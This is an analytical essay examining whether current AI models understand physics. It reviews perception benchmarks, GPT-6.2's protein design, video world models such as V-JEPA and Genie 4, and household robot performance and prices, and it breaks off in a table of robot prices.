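A model can be excellent at the mathematics of physics and still misread a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) begins from this contrast. It cites, among recent achievements, AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern flowing liquids. Yet models from several companies fail one of the paper's own questions, which asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

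Their exam has 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

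The exam shows where models still make mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often they err on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. It also does little to test physical prediction, since only 16 questions are about commonsense and physical reasoning and eight are about causes. Miscounting mugs is a failure of perception, and a model that miscounts them might still correctly predict what would happen to a mug it had detected.

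*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 wrong first answers from 24 models by cause, using visual tasks that people solve intuitively. Errors of perception caused 53%, usually because a model missed a decisive detail or mistook one thing for another. Another 41% were failures of latent inference, in which a model got wrong something that the picture implied but didn't show. Only 5% came from abstract reasoning. The failures of latent inference bear more directly on claim (b), because a picture of a glass on the edge of a table implies that the glass may fall but doesn't show it falling.

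Models do surprisingly well when the question is where things will end up. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can picture a scene after something in it has moved:

| Question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 (low effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How objects are placed relative to one another | 87.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Which or how many objects are near something | 71.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |

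People and models answered different sets of questions, so the gaps between their scores are approximate. People got 84% right when the movement didn't change the answer and 68.5% when it did, mostly because they failed to update their mental picture of the scene.

Because the pictures are specific, a model can't simply recall the answers from text it was trained on. But the question states how the objects move, so the model needs only geometry to work out which ones will be close together after a plate has moved. Predicting whether a push of a given strength would move the plate would also require reasoning about weight and friction.

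### Proteins that nobody had described

Protein design is a harder test of whether a model can do more than repeat what people have written. Whether one protein sticks to another depends on their shapes and the forces between their atoms, and a laboratory can check a new design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. The model received each target's structure, with the attachment site marked, and wrote code to generate a shape that would fit.

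Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. The number of successful designs per target ranged from 1 to 18. A specialized model chose the amino acids for each protein shape, and other models helped decide which candidates to test, so GPT-6.2 contributed mainly the shapes.

An 11% success rate is better than it sounds, because each design had to work in a real laboratory and the model could not have read the answer in advance. In a separate experiment, the model proposed two sequences for the same new shape. They differed in 44 places and both showed signs of binding, which is hard to explain as copying one known protein. But a design can be new as a whole and still reuse familiar pieces, and some scientists suspect that parts of the results come from reproducing training data,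 according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

The ability is also uneven. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*, a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6.2 was right about 93% of the time when it predicted how small molecules attach to proteins, compared with 50% for a specialized model. But when an internal OpenAI model predicted the complete shape of a protein from its sequence, it scored only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a specialized model scored 0.93. This gap would probably be much smaller if general models had learned the physics of folding well.

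### Is it still "from the wording"?

Kurzweil's phrase fits the text-only models of a few years ago better than the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra learned from images and video as well as text, and it discovered the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying things, not by reading them. Its knowledge of proteins probably draws heavily on published structures, which are lists of atomic coordinates. These lists are text in a sense, but they record measurements rather than people's remarks about how things behave.

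The phrase is closer to the truth for touch and force, which most leading models know only from descriptions, footage and textbook physics. The orbit study gives some reason to worry about the textbook physics, since the models of 2025 had the right formula available but mostly failed to apply it to an unlabeled problem. Astra's simulators suggest that newer models are much better at modeling an unfamiliar system, at least when its rules are exact and the models can experiment.

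Kurzweil's broader claim, that AI doesn't know how things would interact, is therefore too sweeping. The best models can discover how things interact in a simple artificial world, and they can often predict how a real scene will look after a given movement. Claim (b) remains plausible for the parts of the job where the outcome depends on friction and weight, which the model has to judge by looking. In a fairer test, a model would see a stack of greasy plates, tilt it slightly once or twice, and then predict the angle at which the top plate will slide.

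## Do models trained on video learn physics that text does not teach?

People rarely write down how well one greasy plate grips another, but a camera records it. Footage of people washing up shows thousands of plates sliding or staying put, so a system that watched enough of it might learn what text leaves out about friction and weight. The two main designs for learning from video are generative models, which predict the next frames, and joint-embedding models, which predict only a summary of them.

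### How the two designs work

Training generative video models, such as Google's Veo and Gemini Omni and OpenAI's Sora, resembles pretraining on text. The network receives part of a video, usually with a written description, and training adjusts its weights to make the real continuation more probable, which means lowering −log P(future frames | past frames, description). Most current models do this indirectly through diffusion, in which developers add random noise to real videos and train the network to remove it. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

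Google's Genie models also respond to actions, so a user can move around in the scene. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains the basic design, which has three parts:

1. An encoder learns to compress each frame into a short code z, and a decoder learns to turn the code back into a frame.
2. Another network compares successive frames and infers a "latent action" a, which is a label for whatever changed, such as the camera turning left.
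3. A third network, F, learns to predict the next code from the current code and the action: zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ).

Predicting video frames is difficult because many details are unpredictable. Suppose a wine glass shatters, and one shard is equally likely to land a meter to the left or a meter to the right. If a network must predict a single position and is trained to minimize squared error, its best prediction is the midpoint, where the shard never lands. In a video, this averaging blurs the image. Diffusion models avoid the blur by producing one possible outcome at a time, but they still have to generate every shard.

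Yann LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the video version, V-JEPA, developers hide part of a video. An encoder E turns the visible part x into a list of numbers, a second encoder Ē does the same for the hidden part y, and a predictor P tries to guess the second list from the first. Training lowers the distance between them:

‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

The encoder is also trained, so it can drop details that nobody could predict, such as where each shard lands, and keep the fact that the glass broke. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same list of numbers. To prevent this, developers make Ē a slowly changing average of earlier versions of E and don't let training adjust it directly.

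### Why LeCun and Li want more than language

One of LeCun's reasons for thinking that language models are a dead end concerns the amount of data people take in through their eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. *A Survey* (2025) reports his related view that people develop their internal models of the world through visual experience, particularly with two eyes.

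People blind from birth learn how objects behave without any of that visual data, which is a problem for this argument, although they do have touch, which current models mostly lack. Leading models have also caught up with children in the amount of visual data they receive. GPT-6 Astra's training drew on a million hours of video, though not all of it went in as footage. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

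LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the answer can never recover, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1% and n = 500, this is less than 1%. But the assumption that models can't recover was wrong. They now reach correct answers through much longer chains of reasoning, because they often check their work and correct it.

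LeCun also argues that an intelligent system should plan by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing the best action, and that predicting the next word is a poor way to do this. GPT-6 Astra did plan by predicting results in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it wrote small simulators. But those games have exact rules, and it would be much harder to write an accurate simulator for a sink full of dishes.

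In her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, best known for the image collection ImageNet, argues for the importance of what she calls spatial intelligence. She says that perception and action drove the evolution of intelligence long before language existed, and that people also use spatial understanding in abstract work. She cites the discovery of the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out partly by building physical models. Because this example comes from science rather than housework, it bears directly on claim (c), that general intelligence requires physical understanding. But it shows how two people solved the problem, and an AI might solve it differently. GPT-6.2, for instance, designed protein shapes by writing code.

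Li wants models that generate consistent three-dimensional scenes and predict how actions change them. She and LeCun both think language is not enough, but they disagree about whether a model should generate the scene. Investors take her approach seriously. *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the chipmaker AMD bought her company, World Labs, for $8.2 billion.

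### Surprise at impossible events

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, which LeCun co-wrote, tested whether V-JEPA had acquired expectations about objects. The researchers showed it pairs of videos that were the same except that one contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA predicted a summary of the upcoming frames, and the researchers measured how far this was from the summary of the actual frames. They took the video with the larger error as V-JEPA's answer for which one was impossible, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

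V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 66% and 62% on two other sets, GRASP and InfLevel. On GRASP, a smaller version of the model got 98% of the questions about support right, compared with 58% for untrained networks, but it was not significantly better than them on solidity or collisions. Even a version trained on 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys.

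V-JEPA learned without any text, so its results are good evidence that video alone can teach some physics. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did the multimodal language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL. This is weaker evidence that V-JEPA's joint-embedding design is better, because VideoMAEv2 had different training data and the language models took a different test, in which the researchers asked them which video was impossible. VideoMAEv2 is also not a modern video generator like Veo.

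In June 2025, Meta released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complex and realistic scenes. Most models scored close to 50%, while people were right nearly every time. Better footage may not be enough to close this gap. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports that training V-JEPA on recordings from cameras worn by young children did not significantly improve its performance on IntPhys 2. But the recordings were a tiny fraction of the video that leading models learn from, so the result doesn't show what a lifetime of such footage would do.

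Meta also released V-JEPA 2 that month. The researchers first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. To plan, the system considers many sequences of movements, predicts the summary each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose summary is closest to that of a photograph of the goal. The arm makes the first movement in that sequence, and the system plans again.

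The arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. The tasks were simple tabletop jobs, and the researchers had to supply photographs of the intermediate steps as well as the final one. Still, the result suggests that a system can learn much of what it needs by watching video, then learn the effects of its own movements from relatively little robot data.

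### Laws of motion, or copies of old videos?

A generative model could produce convincing motion by learning general rules or by imitating similar videos from its training data. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by training video generators on simple shapes in a two-dimensional simulator, where they knew the laws of motion exactly. The generators predicted motion perfectly in situations like those in training, and they improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements. But they failed in situations outside the range of the training data, and making the models larger did not fix this.

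Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the closest training example, matching mostly by color, then by size, velocity and shape. This suggests that a model trained only on red balls and blue squares may treat a blue ball as a blue square. Matching by color is a bad way to learn physics, since a plate's color has almost no effect on how it slides. However, scale did help with new combinations of familiar things, and many unfamiliar kitchens are such combinations.

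*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models on real events. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck. The researchers filmed each one twice from three angles. A model receives either three seconds of video or a single frame, plus a description that doesn't give away the outcome, and generates the next five seconds.

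Most of the score depends on whether things move in the right places at the right times. For example, if the real motion covers 100 pixels, the generated motion covers 100, and 50 pixels are in both, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. A second filming of the same event would score 100 on this scale, because even real dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice.

The best model in January 2025, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones but scored only 10. When Runway Gen 3 generated a video of a burning match being lowered into water, a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

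Those scores are now out of date. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 43.8 when the model starts from a single image and 59.7 when it starts from video. The best single-image model in the original study scored 22.8. The score rose to 63.4 when the model generated several videos and a separate system, WMReward, used V-JEPA 2 to choose the least surprising one, so the best result came from combining the two designs.

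A higher Physics-IQ score doesn't always mean better physics, though. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant motion, such as that of the apparatus, in 59. On their corrected version, which uses a different scoring formula, six models scored between 25 and 35. Clearer prompts raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. Sora 2 had scored 40.6 with the original prompts six months earlier, in October 2025. OpenAI had probably changed something about the service since then.

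### Measuring the physics directly

Two newer tests check whether a generated video obeys particular laws, without comparing it to a real recording. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, rely on relationships that hold whatever the scale of the picture. For instance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at the height it started from should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels:

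H/R = (v² sin² 45° / 2g) / (v² sin 90° / g) = 1/4

The speed v and gravity g cancel, so software can check the ratio by counting pixels. The exam has 40 such tasks. The best of eight models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. Free fall was hard. Every free-fall video passed an automatic check for visual consistency, but the average score was 26.61, and up to 15 of those points were for consistency. The models did best at showing water settling to the same level in connected containers, where all eight scored above 93. This may be partly because a mostly still picture is easier to get right.

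All eight models got no credit for physics on a task that many people would also get wrong. Floating ice melts and releases a stone frozen inside it. The water level should fall, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while the ice holds it up, but only its own volume once it sinks.

These tests may demand more than intuitive physics. On one pendulum task, a 20% error halves the score for that measurement, and few people could imagine a pendulum that accurately. When human raters compared two videos to judge which was more physically correct, they agreed with each other only 58.5% of the time. A low score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a model falls short of people. A low score on IntPhys 2 is better evidence of that, because people found that test easy.

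### What Google claims for Gemini Omni and Genie 4

Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) credits Gemini Omni with an intuitive understanding of physics and an improved understanding of "forces like gravity, kinetic energy and fluid dynamics". Kurzweil may have had this model in mind in June.

In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested the faster Gemini Omni Flash, Google's earlier Veo 3.1 and four models with downloadable weights. They gave the models the first frames of real experiments with two objects and measured whether the objects moved consistently with each other. For example, if one ball falls from twice the height of another, it should take √2 times as long, or about 41% longer. A score of 1 means the relationship holds exactly.

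| What should happen | Gemini Omni Flash | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.2 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall times match the drop heights | 0.295 | 0.524 | 0.540 |
| Two balls rebound to the same fraction of their drop heights | 0.277 | 0.479 | 0.504 |
| Blocks of different mass slide down equal slopes in the same time | 0.852 | 0.387 | 0.709 |
| A hollow cylinder rolls down more slowly than a solid one | 0.784 | 0.669 | 0.729 |
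| A ball released from higher up a ramp pushes a block farther | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Average of all eight phenomena | 0.409 | 0.379 | 0.419 |

Gemini Omni Flash did worse on gravity than the older Veo 3.1, which is hard to reconcile with Google's claim of an improved understanding. It did much better on sliding blocks and rolling cylinders, but a model could do well on both tests by making the two objects in each one move alike. That is right for the blocks and nearly right for the cylinders, since even a very thin-walled hollow cylinder should take only about 15% longer than a solid one. The scores varied widely from scene to scene. The tests didn't cover fluids, so they don't show whether Google's claim about fluid dynamics is true. All six models scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality.

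Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and Google DeepMind says it accurately simulates collisions and aerodynamics. But on its *Genie 4* page, the company acknowledges that object permanence can drift, especially in long simulations or when the user moves around the scene. Object permanence is among the first things infants learn to expect, and a robot can't practice finding a fork behind a serving dish if the fork disappears when the camera turns.

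Neither Gao and colleagues nor Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested Genie 4, so the accuracy of its collisions remains a company claim. Google says simulating the world is crucial to building AGI, partly because AI agents could practice in such simulations. An agent practicing inside Genie can intervene, but the results it sees are only Genie's predictions. If Genie has learned the wrong friction for greasy plates, the agent will learn the same error.

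### Does realistic video require a causal model?

The main argument that models learn physics from video is that they couldn't predict the next frame well without learning how objects move. Motamed and colleagues compare this to language models, which learned grammar by predicting text. But the orbit study showed that a network can predict the positions of planets very well by fitting ellipses, without learning the force that moves them. And by Pearl's argument, even a model that perfectly predicts what usually happens next may not be able to predict what would happen if someone intervened.

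Video generators also get help from language. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a model shows an apple falling, it may have learned how apples behave, or it may only be following a prompt that mentioned a falling apple. Genie 4 relies on language even more. According to Google's page, Gemini models interpret prompts and plan events, which helps to produce plausible sequences of cause and effect. Some of the causal knowledge in a Genie video may therefore come from a model trained largely on text.

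Responding to actions doesn't guarantee a causal model either. A Genie-style model could be trained on videos of the kitchen with the indicator light, in which the lamp comes on and soon the pan starts to steam. The model might label the lamp coming on as an action and learn that steam follows. If a user then switched on only the lamp, the simulated pan might steam, although a real one would stay cold. Latent actions are labels for observed changes, so a model that learns from them can mistake correlation in the footage for causation. V-JEPA 2's robot recordings are better because they include the arm's actual movements, but even these would mislead if whoever controlled the arm chose its movements for reasons the camera couldn't see.

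NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, a conference talk summary, says that users can model counterfactuals by typing changes to the scene. In Pearl's terms, typing a change is at most "doing". "Imagining" would require the model to infer the hidden details of what had already happened, such as how greasy the plate was, and keep them fixed while changing one thing.

So realistic video doesn't imply a causal model, though a video model could still contain one. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether passive video is enough or whether systems must also act. The best test would be to intervene, including with pushes stronger than any in the training data, and compare the model's predictions with what a real plate does.

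### Does video training improve reasoning in language?

If physical understanding is part of general thinking, as Li argues, then training a model on video should help it solve problems posed in words. If the training only helps it make better videos, claim (c) must rest on the narrower argument that some desk work, such as kitchen design, is about physical objects. Even then, the model would have to use what it learned from video in its written answers.

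A 2025 study by Google DeepMind researchers, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, found that Veo 3 could do many visual tasks without task-specific training. It could pick out objects, show how a tool might be used, and solve mazes by generating a video of something moving through them. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. A language model rewrites Veo's prompts and may have solved some of the tasks itself, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes alone. This is evidence that video training can produce some general visual problem-solving ability. The study didn't test whether video training also improves reasoning in text.

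Meta's researchers connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, which then did well on questions about videos. A good video encoder should make a language model better at describing what it is shown, but that doesn't mean the model would be better at a written problem about a wobbly shelf or at a legal argument.

There is also evidence that training on video doesn't automatically give a language model physical judgment. Google trains its main Gemini models on video frames. Yet when Thozhiyoor and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether pairs of objects in videos obeyed physical laws, it was right 54.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Gemini 3 Flash got 66.1%, though both models could presumably have stated the laws correctly.

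Comparing different companies' models adds little evidence. Anthropic lists no video in the training data for Claude Opus 5, but the model did far better than earlier leading models on the ARC-AGI-3 games. So video isn't necessary for strong performance on at least some abstract problems. GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on video, later scored about twice as high as Opus 5, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the higher score to video.

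In a proper test, researchers would train two models with the same design, text and amount of computing, and give only one of them video. They would then ask both models written questions, some about everyday objects and some about subjects such as law or algebra. If the model with video did better only on the questions about objects, that would show video teaches physics that the text had not. If it also did better on law and algebra, the case for (c) would be much stronger.

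## What can household robots do now, and at what price?

Kurzweil's claim that no robot can clear up after dinner is easier to check than his claim about physics, because we can see whether a robot gets the dishes to the sink unbroken.

AI researchers have struggled for decades to build robots that can do chores. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that abstract reasoning is recent, whereas evolution has improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, making people so good at seeing and grasping that they find both easy.

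Robots can now do backflips but struggle to scramble eggs. In *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* (Rogers, 2026), Kanishka Rao, an engineer at the company, says that a backflip requires a robot to understand its own body, while cooking eggs requires it to understand the world. If he is right, Kurzweil's two gaps are largely the same gap.

### From camera images to motor commands

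Most of the leading household robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind built by the company Physical Intelligence. It works in a loop:

1. A vision-language model with about 4 billion weights takes in images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "open the fridge door".
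2. A smaller network, the "action expert", produces the next 50 motor commands. Much as a diffusion model makes a video, it starts from random numbers and refines them, here in five steps.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands. Most of the company's robots execute 50 a second, so this takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Then the model looks again and produces a new set.

Training resembles pretraining on text. It adjusts the weights to raise log π(a | o, C), where a is the sequence of commands in a recording, o is the robot's recent observations, and C is the instruction and other context. Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. Others show robots making mistakes. Labels rate the quality of each attempt from 1 to 5, and the developers request a 5 when they use the robot.

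A second model breaks a job such as cleaning a kitchen into steps. A small world model can also generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, as a target for the action expert. The robot may therefore use some physical prediction as well as imitation. But it has no sense of touch, since its inputs are images and joint positions.

### Why a dinner table is hard

Holding a glass shows why touch matters. If two fingers press on opposite sides with force N each, friction can support a weight of up to 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with about 2.9 newtons, but if the glass is greasy and μ is 0.1, that rises to nearly 15, which might crack a thin glass. A person feels the glass start to slip and tightens their grip, while a robot without touch has to see it slip or guess the right force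 beforehand.

A robot clearing a table might have to pick up a fork or a soggy napkin next, and each needs a different grip. Mistakes also accumulate. Suppose the robot handles each of 20 items correctly 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, it will clear the table only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it can recover from four mistakes in five, the figure rises to about 80%. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors applies better to clearing dishes than to generating text, because a robot can't undo breaking a plate.

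### How robots do in unfamiliar places

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model in three real homes that weren't in its training data. Two-armed robots on wheels received orders such as "place the dishes in the sink" and worked out the steps themselves. The researchers ran each task ten times, and many tasks took two to five minutes. They scored partial progress, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. They report that the robots succeeded consistently, but had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with a spill that the robot's arm blocked from view.

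In mock homes, a model trained on data from 104 other locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. The first model's training also included data from other kinds of robots and from the web.

A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed more of the instructions correctly than the earlier models did. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90% on tasks the model had trained on, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot.

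Outside researchers got much lower figures. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, had paid operators test eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The operators made up tasks using whatever was nearby, and the systems had not practiced them. No system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category, such as stacking things or handling cloth. But when five of the systems were trained on 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot in the same place, the best of them became fairly reliable.

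| Conditions | Source | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | Ai and colleagues | Often over 90% |
| New tasks, or familiar tasks on a different robot | Ai and colleagues | 60–80% |
| After 100 demonstrations per task (π0.5 on two types of robot) | Nguyen and colleagues | 84% and 94% |
| No practice, easiest tasks (all systems) | Nguyen and colleagues | 30.7% |
| No practice, hardest tasks (all systems) | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.4% |

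The two teams' results differ, but they could both be right. Physical Intelligence chose its own tasks and used its own robots, while Nguyen and colleagues included cheap arms and awkward jobs and didn't test π0.7. The humanoid in their study, a Unitree G1, did worst, completing none of its five tasks even after the models had trained on demonstrations.

The result closest to Kurzweil's example comes from *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), in which a one-armed robot scored 86.6% at cleaning a table. The score is an average over ten attempts, with partial credit for each step completed, so a robot that left one dish behind every time could earn a similar score.

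Company videos are harder to interpret. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind showed Gemini Robotics 2 controlling a humanoid's whole body, and robots running it fetched snacks, changed lightbulbs and tied knots. The videos show that the robots could do these tasks at least once, but not how often they failed. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) says that footage of humanoids, including those from Tesla and Figure, is usually real but rarely shows what a robot can do unaided on an ordinary day.

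So Kurzweil was roughly right. Robots can already carry dishes to the sink in an unfamiliar kitchen, but none of these results shows that a robot can reliably do the whole job alone.

### Is it physics, eyes or hands?

A robot dropping a plate is not always evidence for Kurzweil's view that AI doesn't know how things interact. The robot may have failed to detect grease on the plate, closed its fingers too slowly, or had too little practice handling plates.

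One way to separate these causes is to let a person control the same robot. The start-up Tau Robotics does this commercially. According to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, the company began sending humanoids to homes in San Francisco in late July 2026, each controlled jointly by AI and a remote operator who watches through its cameras. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek news report, says that with an operator's help the robots can load and unload a dishwasher, make a bed and scrub a bathtub. One customer thought his robot wiped surfaces well but cleaned the bath less well.

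If a person can do these chores through a robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's body is good enough for them, and most of what is missing must be in the AI. The missing part isn't necessarily an understanding of physics, though, because the operator also contributes visual skill and years of experience using their hands.

In a more careful comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten expert operators to fold a shirt using a large industrial robot on which none of them had folded one before. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of their attempts, and the model π0.7, which had never folded laundry on that robot either, succeeded in 80%. The operators knew how cloth behaves, so their failures were probably due to the clumsy, unfamiliar robot. The model may have failed for other reasons, but its understanding of cloth put it at no obvious disadvantage on this task.

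Another approach is to have an AI with strong general abilities control the robot. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers connected the model to eight robot setups. They gave it written information about each robot, such as its joint limits and sometimes where to grasp, but no demonstrations.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
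| Folding cloth (one of the robots) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things around a room | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

These samples are small, so a robot that could insert a plug 20% of the time would still fail all 11 attempts about one time in 12. But the difference in success rates between placing objects and inserting plugs is too large to be luck.

The researchers traced the failures to several causes:

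- **Sight.** One robot dropped a flower beside a vase because its camera couldn't see the vase's mouth. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the mouth, and the flower went in.
- **Hardware.** An overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. A robot hand reached 62°C after its fingers stalled during repeated attempts at a grasp.
- **Checking the result.** In a simulation, Astra saw a mug's handle overlap a peg in the camera image and concluded that the mug was hanging on it. The mug ended up on the table.
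- **Predicting side effects.** In another simulation, Astra had already hung up a pair of headphones. It went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

The headphones are the best example of Kurzweil's diagnosis, because Astra failed to predict the effect of its own action. The mug is a mixed case, because Astra misread the picture, but someone with a better sense of how mugs hang might have checked that the peg went through the handle.

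If poor physical understanding were the main problem, then having Astra review another model's movements should remove most failures. In simulation, π0.5 completed 7% of a difficult set of tasks by itself, and Astra completed 16%. When Astra reviewed and corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed, they completed up to 26%. Adding notes that Astra had made from demonstrations raised this to 54%. Better reasoning helped a lot, but so did information about how to do the particular task. (Astra also plans and notices mistakes, so physical understanding can't take all the credit for its contribution.)

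So understanding physics seems to be one of several problems, and it is hard to separate from sensing. A robot without touch is unlikely to learn how greasy a plate is before the plate slips.

### The missing 100,000 years

Roboticists disagree about how to fix this. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the main problem is a lack of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he says a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time, which matched video to motor commands, covered about one year. At that rate, collecting enough data for a robot equivalent of ChatGPT would take about 100,000 years.

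Goldberg doubts that robots can learn to handle objects from simulation or online video. Simulation is good enough for teaching robots to walk or fly, but picking things up depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic surface features. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

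Goldberg recommends combining learning with conventional engineering, such as programs that use geometry to calculate how an arm should move. Companies can then put robots to work on narrow jobs and collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out. Goldberg accepts that learning alone will eventually be the better approach, but he disagrees with the optimists about when that will happen.

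Companies already collect data faster than the 100,000-year figure assumes. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours in one year, or about 11 years' worth. If the industry started there and doubled the amount it collected each year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in a little over 13 years. Quadrupling the amount each year would shorten that to between seven and eight. Both are too slow for 2029, so Kurzweil's date requires robots to learn from far less data than Goldberg's comparison suggests.

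Some evidence suggests that they can. π0.5 used only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots, because it learned so much from other sources. Astra had no training on the robots it controlled, but it placed rigid objects almost every time. However, Goldberg would expect its failures with plugs, because plugging them in requires precise contact.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gave a median estimate of five years for a robot that could run a household. He expects useful robots to enter homes and improve from experience. People can correct them as they work, even just by telling them what to pick up next, and language models give them common sense about hazards such as slippery floors.

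Patel objected that self-driving cars took well over a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to real use. Levine replied that perception is far better than it was in 2009, and that household mistakes do less harm. Parents may let a child wash dishes alone years before they let the child drive. The lower risk is a good reason to expect faster learning in the kitchen, though a family may be less forgiving of a robot that regularly breaks plates than of a child who does.

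Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who argued in 1991 against internal models, thinks more of the current kind of data won't be enough. Human hands are full of sensors for pressure, slip and vibration, and video doesn't record what they detect. He thinks even 100,000 years of footage would leave out much of what makes people dexterous.

The evidence so far suggests that Brooks is right about some tasks and wrong about others. π0.7 folds shirts without touch, and Tau's operators clean bathrooms by watching a screen. Touch probably matters most for jobs like inserting a plug or gripping a greasy glass, where the important contact is small, hidden or quick. If so, a robot might be able to clear most of a table by sight but still risk breaking the wine glasses.

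### What an hour of housework costs

Home robots already cost much less than $100,000, at least according to their makers:

| Robot | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | A wheeled robot with two claws, which owners train themselves |
| Weave Isaac 1 | $8,000 | A robot designed to fold clothes and make beds |
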